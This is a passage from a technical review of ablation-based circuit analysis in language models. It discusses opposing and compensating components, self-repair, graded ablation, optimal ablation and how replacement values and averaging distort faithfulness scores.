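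This criterion works for finding heads that help with the task, but not for finding every component that strongly affects it, since a group of heads that changes the margin by 0.99 nats clearly matters to the output. Gao and Gao describe the remaining late heads as, on balance, brakes. The circuit overshoots because it keeps the readers but omits some of the components that counteract them.

Ablating the same head could improve agreement with the intact model in one Qwen circuit and worsen it in the other. If ablating head 31.30 added 0.13 nats inside each circuit, as it does in the intact model, the 79-head circuit's shortfall on symbol labels would shrink from 0.28 to 0.15 nats, while the 189-head circuit's overshoot would grow from 0.89 to 1.02 nats.

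The benefit of ablating a head may disappear when other heads are ablated too. In layers 22 and 23, Gao and Gao ablated the heads outside an earlier version of the circuit, first individually and then together. On rare labels, the individual effects added up to −0.01 nats because gains and losses cancelled, but the joint effect was −0.36 nats. Removing some heads had helped while the others were running, but it no longer helped once the others were gone.

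### When the model's answer is wrong

In the examples so far, the intact model was usually right and the opposing components only made it less certain, but such components can also be strong enough to make it wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models on a simple coding task that requires closing one to four open parentheses. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the model should produce three closing parentheses, which are a single token. All seven models were nearly perfect with one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models were never right when there were four to close.

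Rai and colleagues converted each head's output directly into logits and checked which of the four possible tokens had the highest logit. Some heads were much more reliable than the full model. In CodeLlama-7b, one head ranked the right token first almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. Most components were right for only one number of parentheses, and many raised the logits of both the right token and a wrong one. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

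To test this, Rai and colleagues left the unreliable components running and multiplied the outputs of the reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. This is steering rather than ablation, but it shifts the balance toward the reliable heads, as removing the unreliable components would. The prompts all followed one template, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated the gains. The improvements were smaller on two-number arithmetic, where the largest raised Pythia-6.9b's score on multiplication from 14% to 35%.

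The steered GPT-2 XL disagrees with the original on nearly every prompt with three or four parentheses, because the original is always wrong on those prompts. A faithful circuit for the original's behaviour would have to reproduce these mistakes, so it would need the unreliable components. A circuit containing only the reliable heads would explain how the model could have answered correctly, but not why it gets these prompts wrong.

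These unreliable components differ from copy-suppression heads such as head 10.7, which lowers a particular prediction in response to other components and improves the model's loss overall. In the parentheses task, the unreliable components favour a wrong token, and Rai and colleagues found no clear general benefit from them. Amplifying the 20 best heads lowered CodeLlama-7b's score on a standard set of programming problems only slightly, from 30.5% to 29.9%, and raised Llama2-7b's from 11.6% to 17.1%. But their method adds up each component's separate contribution, and they note that it may overlook components that suppress noise.

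### Why models develop opposing components

The toy model of Nguyen, Bair and Kolter shows how training can keep a component that hurts performance on one task, but it doesn't explain why particular opposing components form. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories for negative heads: they limit overconfidence, they correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or they counter a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out. The third theory cannot fully explain negative heads, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

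If the second theory is right, copying should come before suppression or develop alongside it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on IOI at different stages of training and found that copying came first. Early in training, the models temporarily prefer the repeated name, "John". At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chooses correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, even though its predictions of ordinary text keep improving.

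Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that write the repeated name during this phase. They replaced the heads' outputs with an average from prompts in which no name was repeated. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another. The logit difference rose by 0.18 to 0.80 across the four models they tested. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that the heads copy the name they read.

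The head that most strongly lowers the repeated name's logit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model was barely active at this stage, giving less than 1% of its attention to that name. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the trained version of this head into the early model, and did the same with its counterparts in two larger models. The transplants recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that training produced.

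In these models, suppression raises the task score because the suppressed name is the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score because they suppress "Mary", the correct name. Whether a suppressing head raises or lowers the score depends on which token the other heads are copying.

The origin of the brakes is still unknown. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many examples, where the bias towards recent labels does more harm, would strengthen them, but it did not. After 400 training steps, ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same training on prompts with few examples.

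### How far opposition explains the improvement

A circuit can fall short of the model's output because it keeps opposing components, or overshoot because it leaves some of them out, as the 189-head circuit does. Removing a helpful component, such as a reader, can also improve agreement by correcting an overshoot. The 79-head circuit went from overshooting to falling short when only the replacement values changed, so the apparent excess or shortfall may come from the test itself.

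A component's opposition to the answer in the intact network also doesn't reliably predict its effect inside a circuit. Head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers predict it. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress and its negative contribution shrinks, which partly offsets the lost support for "Mary".

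## Components that compensate when others are removed

Self-repair is a change in later components that makes up for part of the loss from ablating an earlier one. A later component can do this by opposing the answer less, as head 10.7 does when the name movers are ablated, by supporting the answer more, or by becoming active only after the ablation. The network can end up with the same score in each case, but ablating the compensating component as well has different effects.

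### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had found every head that copies "Mary" to the output. They ablated all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching in the ablated network and found other heads doing the copying. They called the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers".

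They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A network trained this way can't depend on any single part, so it might learn spare copies of important ones. A year later, other researchers found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2.

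When Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ablated the name movers again but froze the backups' outputs at their values from the intact network to prevent compensation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' compensation therefore does raise the logit difference, but by only about half of the 1.11 increase in their direct contribution. One possible reason is that later components, such as head 11.10, suppress "Mary" less when the backups write less of it.

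The response is also specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much removing the name movers increased the effect of ablating each one. A backup head ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance.

However, the backups are already active in the intact network, where they contribute 0.57. Two of them, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their output in response to the ablation. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so they don't receive the name movers' output. If their effect on the answer grew, the change must have happened in later layers or in the final normalisation step.

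### The Hydra effect and the search for mechanisms

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. They used resample ablation on whole layers while the model recalled facts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds directly to the predicted token's logit, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. If a layer adds 1.0 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, other layers have made up the remaining 0.4.

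"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when one attention layer is ablated, another often compensates. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads. The paper also reports that some late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top prediction, much as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), the most systematic of the early studies, examines single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts, the network restored more than the ablated head had contributed. They identified two mechanisms for self-repair.

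One source of compensation is LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the network computes its logits. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that writes a large term usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor falls and the remaining terms are scaled up. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 3.5, and ablating it reduces the divisor by 5%. The remaining 3.0 becomes 3.0/0.95 = 3.16, which recovers about a third of the lost 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

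Layer normalization can't explain all of the compensation, because it multiplies every contribution by the same positive number and so can't change a contribution's sign. When Gong and colleagues fixed the divisor at its value in the intact network, the effect of the backup name movers still grew about 80% as much as it had without this change.

The second mechanism involves a few late MLP neurons that partly erase what an earlier head writes. When the head is ablated, these neurons have less to respond to and erase less. This effect, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, raises the score without any component starting to support the answer.

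Neither mechanism accounted for all the repair, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation was unlikely. One hypothesis they discussed for why self-repair exists is iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small correction to the current prediction. If so, an ablation that makes the prediction worse gives later layers more to correct, and they would compensate even if training had never prepared them for missing components.

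### A responsive version of the three-component example

In the earlier example, a contributed 3, b contributed 2 and n always contributed −1.5. Now let n respond to the other two:

n = −0.3(a + b)

The intact network still has a score of 3.5, since n = −0.3 × 5 = −1.5. Ablating a changes n to −0.6, so the score becomes 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The score falls by only 2.1, although a contributed 3, because n now subtracts 0.9 less. This looks like repair, but n follows the same rule as before and still lowers the score.

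Removing a component can still bring the output closer to the original. In the circuit {a, n}, with b ablated, n contributes −0.9 and the score is 2.1. Removing n raises the score to 3.0, which is closer to the original 3.5.

| Components kept | Score if n is fixed at −1.5 | Score if n = −0.3(a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, n (intact) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| a, b | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| a, n | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| a | 3.0 | 3.0 |

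Dropping n from {a, n} reduces the gap by 1.5 when n is fixed but by only 0.9 when n responds, because its opposing effect has already weakened before it is removed. In the responsive version, the KL divergence still falls from 0.045 to 0.004.

More generally, if a circuit keeps total support s from components like a and b, it scores 0.7s with n and s without it. Removing n brings the score closer to 3.5 whenever s is above zero and below about 4.1, which is 82% of the full support of 5. Above that threshold, the score is closer with n included.

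### Grading an ablation

A single deletion can't show whether n follows such a rule. Suppose instead that n stays at −1.5 as long as at least a quarter of a's signal is left, and switches to −0.6 below that. The two rules give the same result when a is deleted and differ only when part of its signal remains.

| Share of a's signal left | n responding in proportion | n as a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
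| 50% | −1.05 | −1.5 |
| 0% | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, apply this idea to language models. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, in pairs that differ in a single fact. Suppose a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. If a researcher sets the activation to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

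At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement of the pair is the input. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, which is evidence for the wrong answer.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose λ, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Zero ablation gives λ = 0 only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation with a balanced reference set gives 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a pair whose two activations are close together, and it reached 5.1 in absolute value in this study. Resample ablation from similar prompts often gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer or the opposite answer. Researchers who ablate the same neuron in two different studies may therefore measure different amounts of compensation.

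### What happened at intermediate doses

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly affects the answer. Replacing the core's values with those from the other member of the pair reduced the models' preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. Setting the core to the midpoint between the two values would probably reduce the preference less, since a full swap also adds evidence for the wrong answer.

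They then selected 81 components in later layers whose output directly raises or lowers words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were mainly parts of attention heads. At each dose, they measured a component's contribution by exchanging its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the score fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer. They fitted a straight line to the results:

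E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the component's contribution, own is its contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, so that its contribution rises as the core's signal is withdrawn, and a relay if γ is positive, so that its contribution falls with the signal. In the three-component example, grading a gives n an own value of −0.6 and a γ of −0.9.

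Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The table shows one counterweight from each of the four models, measured on true statements. Ahmad and colleagues chose these four from the components with the best-fitting lines, so most other components fit a line less closely.

| Model | Contribution in intact model | Contribution with core fully swapped |
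|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −1.42 | +0.47 |
| Qwen | −2.86 | −0.50 |
| Mistral | −0.77 | +0.02 |

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A component that stayed at its resting value and then switched on would have been far from the line at some of these doses. The same counterweights responded in the base versions of the models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

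The response is smooth but not exactly linear. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the held-out doses. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits most components. Some of the paper's most striking changes, such as the Qwen neuron's move from strong opposition to strong support, occur only at these extreme doses, which push the core past the values it normally takes.

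### The backup name movers at graded doses

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, they varied the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. The table gives the slopes with their signs reversed, so each figure is how much a head's contribution rises when the name movers' signal goes from normal to neutral.

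| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Rise in contribution | Reliable straight-line response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | 0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | 0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | 0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | 0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | 0.018 | yes |
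| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | 0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | 0.004 | no |

Most of the compensation here comes from head 10.7, which suppresses "Mary" less. These layers contain six of the eight backup heads on Wang and colleagues' list (head 11.6 is not on that list). Four of the six responded reliably, and the other two showed no clear response. The four heads' increases total 0.25, less than a third of head 10.7's increase.

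This result and the 0.57 that Gong and colleagues lost by freezing the backups come from different experiments, so they don't necessarily conflict. Gong and colleagues zeroed all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 free to respond and measured each head separately. Both results are consistent with the backups helping somewhat more than before and head 10.7 opposing less, but they don't show how much of the total repair comes from each.

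Only head 11.10 had a clearly curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it received much of the name movers' signal through head 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When they graded head 10.7 together with the name movers, head 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, because head 10.7's own compensation had been masking it.

Across the ten heads, the size of a head's response correlates at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output aligns with the weights that help determine where that head attends. The response size does not correlate with how well the output aligns with the weights that determine what the head copies. This suggests that the name movers affect where later heads attend, although ten heads are too few to establish a general rule.

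### Whether one mechanism is enough

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the later components respond to the signal all the time and an ablation only reveals this. Copy suppression and anti-erasure both fit this account. The backup name movers also fit it, or at least fit it better than they fit the idea that they are dormant until an ablation activates them.

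The evidence does not rule out switches altogether. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with almost no response in the intact network could still activate when another is removed. The doses were also averaged over hundreds of pairs, so a neuron that switched on sharply, but at a different dose for each pair, would still show a smooth average response.

LayerNorm also makes it hard to give a single explanation for self-repair. In three of the models, Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the featured counterweight's response. But their intervention gives the core a different value instead of deleting it, so the residual stream need not shrink. They say the result does not carry over to deletion, which Rushing and Nanda studied. LayerNorm's rescaling therefore remains a separate cause of self-repair under ordinary ablation.

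A component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer, so the word "counterweight" can mislead too. One part of an attention head in Mistral has an own value of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It contributes about +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 when the core is neutral, so it supports the answer in both cases, but more when the core's signal is missing. Ahmad and colleagues report the slopes of the backup name movers but not the heads' own values, and the slopes alone don't show whether those heads opposed "Mary" to begin with.

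The alignment of the weights gives only limited extra support. In the four larger models, it predicts which components respond most strongly, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, but it predicts the size of a component's ordinary contribution about equally well. It also does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

Graded ablation has therefore changed the likely explanation of some well-known cases, but it has not overturned Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that several mechanisms contribute. The test covers true-or-false judgements in four larger models and one other task in GPT-2 small. In the larger models, it covers only components whose output relates to words for truth and falsity.

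### When removing a compensating component helps

Whether removing a component improves agreement depends less on how much it has compensated than on whether it still lowers the score afterwards. If a circuit's score falls short of the original by r, removing a component that contributes d brings the score closer when d is negative and smaller in size than 2r. On the straight-line account, d is roughly the component's own value once an ablation has made the core neutral. A counterweight with a negative own value then lowers the score by less than before but still lowers it, so removing it can still bring the score closer to the original.

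By this report's count, 33 of the 52 counterweights have negative own values, though several are close to zero. The other 19 support the answer once the core is neutral, so removing them from a circuit that falls short of the original output would widen the gap. These values come from networks in which only the core was changed, and they could differ when a whole complement is ablated.

Ahmad and colleagues measured one case of each kind on 50 pairs per model. They fully swapped the core, then swapped one counterweight's activation with its value on the partner statement.

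| Model, true statements | Intact score | Core swapped | Core and counterweight swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 6.4 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| Gemma | about 4.4 | 1.55 | 1.08 |

In Qwen, the second intervention moved the score back towards the intact model's because the neuron was still opposing the answer, even though it had compensated by changing its contribution from −2.86 to about −0.5. In Gemma, the counterweight had switched to supporting the answer, so disturbing it moved the score further from the intact model's. On these true statements, the counterweight had been offsetting 17% of the drop in score caused by the core swap.

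The Qwen result matches the responsive three-component example, but the swaps insert the partner statement's values, whereas a true ablation would remove the information. The comparison also covers only the score for "true" against "false", so it doesn't show whether the full output distribution moved closer to the original.

### Backups that respond too strongly

A backup that supports the answer can also make its own removal helpful, if it adds too much. Suppose that a circuit without the backup would fall short by s, and that the backup adds w. With the backup, the circuit misses the intact score by |s − w|. Removing it brings the score closer when this is greater than s, which means

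w > 2s

Removing a backup component brings the output closer to the original only if the backup adds more than twice what the ablated component contributed. If the ablated component contributed 3 and its backup adds 5, the output is 2 too high, but removing the backup would leave it 3 too low.

The requirement is easier to meet when the circuit also omits an opposing component. If that component contributes −1.5, the shortfall without the backup is only 1.5, so ablating the backup brings the output closer to the original if the backup adds more than 3. A backup that exactly replaces a lost contribution of 3 is at this threshold.

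None of the studies discussed here has directly tested whether removing a backup can bring an ablated network's output closer to the original. Rushing and Nanda's overcorrections show that the total response to an ablation can exceed the loss on some prompts, but not that a single backup exceeded the loss by enough for its removal to have this effect. In Gong and colleagues' experiment on the backup name movers, the ablated network scored an average of 2.29, below the intact network's 2.57. Preventing the backups from responding lowered the score further, which suggests that removing them moves the output further from the original on average.

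## Errors from replacement values, score ratios and averaging

Removing a component can also bring the output closer to the original when the component neither opposes the answer nor compensates for a loss. Ablating other components may have caused the error that the removal repairs, or researchers may calculate the score in a way that shows an improvement where there is none.

### Damage from the inserted value

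If a circuit test uses unusual replacement values, a component that reads them may write something harmful even though it normally helps. Ablating that component as well then repairs damage that the test caused.

Suppose component k reads the output of another component, u, and adds 2u − 1.5 to the task score. u outputs 1 on every prompt of the task, so k adds 0.5. The other components add 3.0 and u has no direct effect on the score, so the intact network scores 3.5. A researcher tests a circuit that contains k but not u.

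| Replacement value for u | Score with k | Score without k | Closer to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1.5 | 3.0 | without k |
| 1 (mean ablation) | 3.5 | 3.0 | with k |

With zero ablation, the circuit falls short by 2 and k contributes −1.5, so removing k meets the condition for an improvement. But k supports the answer in the intact network. Its contribution is negative here only because the researcher set u to a value it never has.

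Mean ablation avoids the problem here because u doesn't vary. But if u were 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, its mean would be 1, which is again a value it never has. The reference set also matters. Gao and Gao found that averages from natural text made their test of the in-context learning circuit useless.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can damage the output. It can delete information about the input that later components needed, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. An inserted value can make the network process the prompt as if it were a different one. It can also conflict with information from the components still running, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

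They argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion. To get closer to this, they replace the component A with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact network's output on prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output with A set to a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. E averages over the task's prompts. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

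No other replacement value chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant. If an ablation draws its values at random, its expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information about the current prompt as the optimal constant, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond the optimal constant's to spoofing.

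The comparison used single heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The table shows the optimal constant's loss as a share of each other method's loss, for the median component.

| Replacement value | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this method's |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Output on a random IOI prompt | 17.7% |
| Mean over prompts with three unrelated names | 31.7% |
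| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% |
| Output on the same sentence with three unrelated names | 88.9% |

On this reading, the inserted value caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Resampling did much less additional damage when the replacement came from the same sentence with new names. That sentence matches the original almost everywhere, so the inserted value rarely conflicts with the other components. The value also carries some information about the prompt, such as its wording, so the argument that the optimal constant must be best doesn't apply to this method.

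The differences are also large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits under each method. At 1,000 edges, the circuits they found with optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than with same-sentence resampling, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling from random prompts. A circuit of a given size can therefore look eight times worse because of its replacement values. A further ablation might offset any of that additional error.

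Li and Janson also compared the hand-made IOI circuit with circuits found by search. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence 29% lower than the hand-made one. With the other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing inflates the hand-made circuit's error. If they are right, a search can improve agreement by cutting edges that carry misleading values, even if the intact network uses those edges. However, this interpretation assumes that the hand-made circuit contains the right components.

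*Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because every value of a component may convey some information to the rest of the network. The method can also hide an opposing component. If a component lowers the score by 1.5 on every prompt, a constant replacement value can do the same, and ablating the component then changes nothing. Only the part of its opposition that varies between prompts affects the result.

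The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues uses a version of optimal ablation in which the constants minimise cross-entropy loss on the task data, so they are optimised for right answers instead of agreement with the intact network. Such a constant can push the task score above the original. The benchmark also fits the constants before the search, one component at a time, so they may not be the best values when many components are ablated together.

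### How far the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
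| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled output, or random noise |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove normal activations from a normal run, or restore them in a run on an altered prompt |
| Set of components | The circuit or its complement |

They then changed some of these choices for three published circuits. The best known is the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves the connections between the circuit's heads active, including those that are not in the circuit.

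When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, the median score rose well above 100%, and the average was close to 150%. Under these conditions, then, those connections had lowered the task score on balance. But the circuit's agreement with the model became worse, because its score went from 13% below the model's to about 50% above it. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because the test with edges and specific positions best fits the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

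Other changes moved the score as well:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Scores fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position instead of following the positions in the circuit's description.
- The circuit scored higher on prompts that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", where "Mary" is the right answer in both.
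- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts behind each mean. A mean over a few prompts may still contain traces of particular names and push the output towards them.

The second circuit completes argument names in the documentation of a Python function, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, so the original researchers could have trusted it more or less depending on the method they used. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions sharply reduced its scores, which suggests that it relies on computation at other positions.

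The third circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole network gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0% for both the fully ablated network and the circuit, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the network towards a wrong answer. The circuit's score of 0% therefore doesn't show that it is missing more than a network that guesses. The original researchers only wanted to locate the part of the model that recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues say that the result doesn't contradict them.

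The replacement value can even determine whether a component belongs in the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Both results are correct for their own test, because the tests differ in whether working out the positions is part of the task.

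Switching from nodes to edges doesn't always raise the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the sequence. They tested each circuit with only its selected edges, and again with every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. The additional edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, whereas in the IOI circuit they had lowered the logit difference. Because the effect can go either way, a researcher can't correct a node-based score for the additional edges without running the edge test.

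### A circuit that outscores the model on changed prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both the right name and the wrong one. Such a prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired and John gave a drink to". The circuit is supposed to rule out the name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice.

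The circuit did better than the full model when the prompt repeated "Mary". Its faithfulness ratio was 0.895 on ordinary prompts, 1.285 with one repetition and 2.586 with two.

Nainani and colleagues attribute the result to the test's mean ablation. The circuit includes the heads that detect repeated names, but only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces the same heads' output with a mean, so the signal that "Mary" is also a repeat never reaches the rest of the circuit. The intact network does receive that signal. Restoring the missing paths lowered the ratio to about 0.77.

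The ratio can rise above 1 because the circuit scores higher or because the full model scores lower. The circuit can't detect the second "Mary", so its score might be the same on all three kinds of prompt. In that case, the reported ratios would mean that the full model scored 30% lower with one repetition and 65% lower with two.

The omitted signal opposes the right answer on the changed prompts, so in that sense the overshoot reflects something real in the network. But on ordinary prompts "Mary" occurs only once and the signal is absent, so the overshoot is not evidence of an opposing component in the task for which Wang and colleagues proposed the circuit.

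### Small denominators

The faithfulness ratio divides by the difference between the intact network's score and that of the empty circuit. If the two are nearly equal on some prompt, even a modest error produces an enormous ratio. Suppose that the empty circuit scores 0 on both of these prompts:

| | Intact score | Circuit score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
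| Average of the two rows | 2.05 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

The average of the two ratios is 5.4, but the ratio of the average scores is 2.0/2.05, or 0.98. Neither figure shows that the circuit's score differs from the full model's by about one logit on each prompt. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by averaging the ratios than by dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues had done. On some individual prompts, the ratio was tens of thousands of percent.

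A single extreme ratio could explain the average of 3.48 in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. The paper studies sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", which can continue with a comma or with "was". The circuit has 65 features from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The 3.48 is the average of a separate ratio for each sentence, and the dataset has only 24 sentences of this type. If 23 of them had a ratio of 1, one sentence with a ratio of about 60 would produce the reported average. That could happen if, on that sentence, the intact network scored 0.05 above the empty circuit and the circuit scored 3 above it.

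The paper gives a different explanation, that the circuit probably lacks many features that favour the comma. As evidence, it reports that the ratio approached 1, slowly and with reversals, as more features were added. But this fits both explanations, because the ratio must reach 1 on every sentence once the circuit contains the whole network, however small the denominators are. The paper doesn't report the denominators, so the cause remains open. It also describes 3.48 as a logit difference several times the full model's, but an average of ratios doesn't establish that.

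The search and the test also used different scores. The search selected features by their effect on the difference between two probabilities, while the faithfulness ratio uses the difference between two logits. A set of features that is well balanced on one scale may not be on the other.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

Dividing the averages avoids tiny denominators but lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If a circuit scores 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on another, its mean gap is 0 and its ratio is 1, the same values a perfect match would give.

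A removal can then appear to improve agreement while making it worse on every prompt. Suppose the intact network scores 3.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2.5 on both. Component v contributes −3 on the first prompt and +1 on the second. As in the three-component example, there are only two possible answers.

| | Score on prompt 1 | Score on prompt 2 | Gap between mean scores | Mean distance per prompt | Mean KL divergence |
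|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with v | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Circuit without v | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.073 |

On average, v contributes −1 and the circuit falls short by 1, so the averages satisfy the condition for an improvement, and ablating v closes the average gap completely. But on each prompt, ablating v doubles the distance between the circuit's output and the original, and the mean KL divergence more than triples.

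If e is the error on a prompt, then

mean of e² = (mean of e)² + variance of e

The gap between mean scores measures only the first term on the right. Removing v reduces that term from 1 to 0 and raises the variance from 0 to 4. KL divergence is less vulnerable. It is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel if researchers calculate it for each prompt before averaging.

Scores for real circuits vary this much. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the percentage of the logit difference recovered varied by up to 50 points across the middle half of the prompts. They warn that a circuit may have a good average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out, and they recommend also reporting the worst case. Single components vary too, as head 10.7 does on ordinary text.

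### Overshoot without clipping

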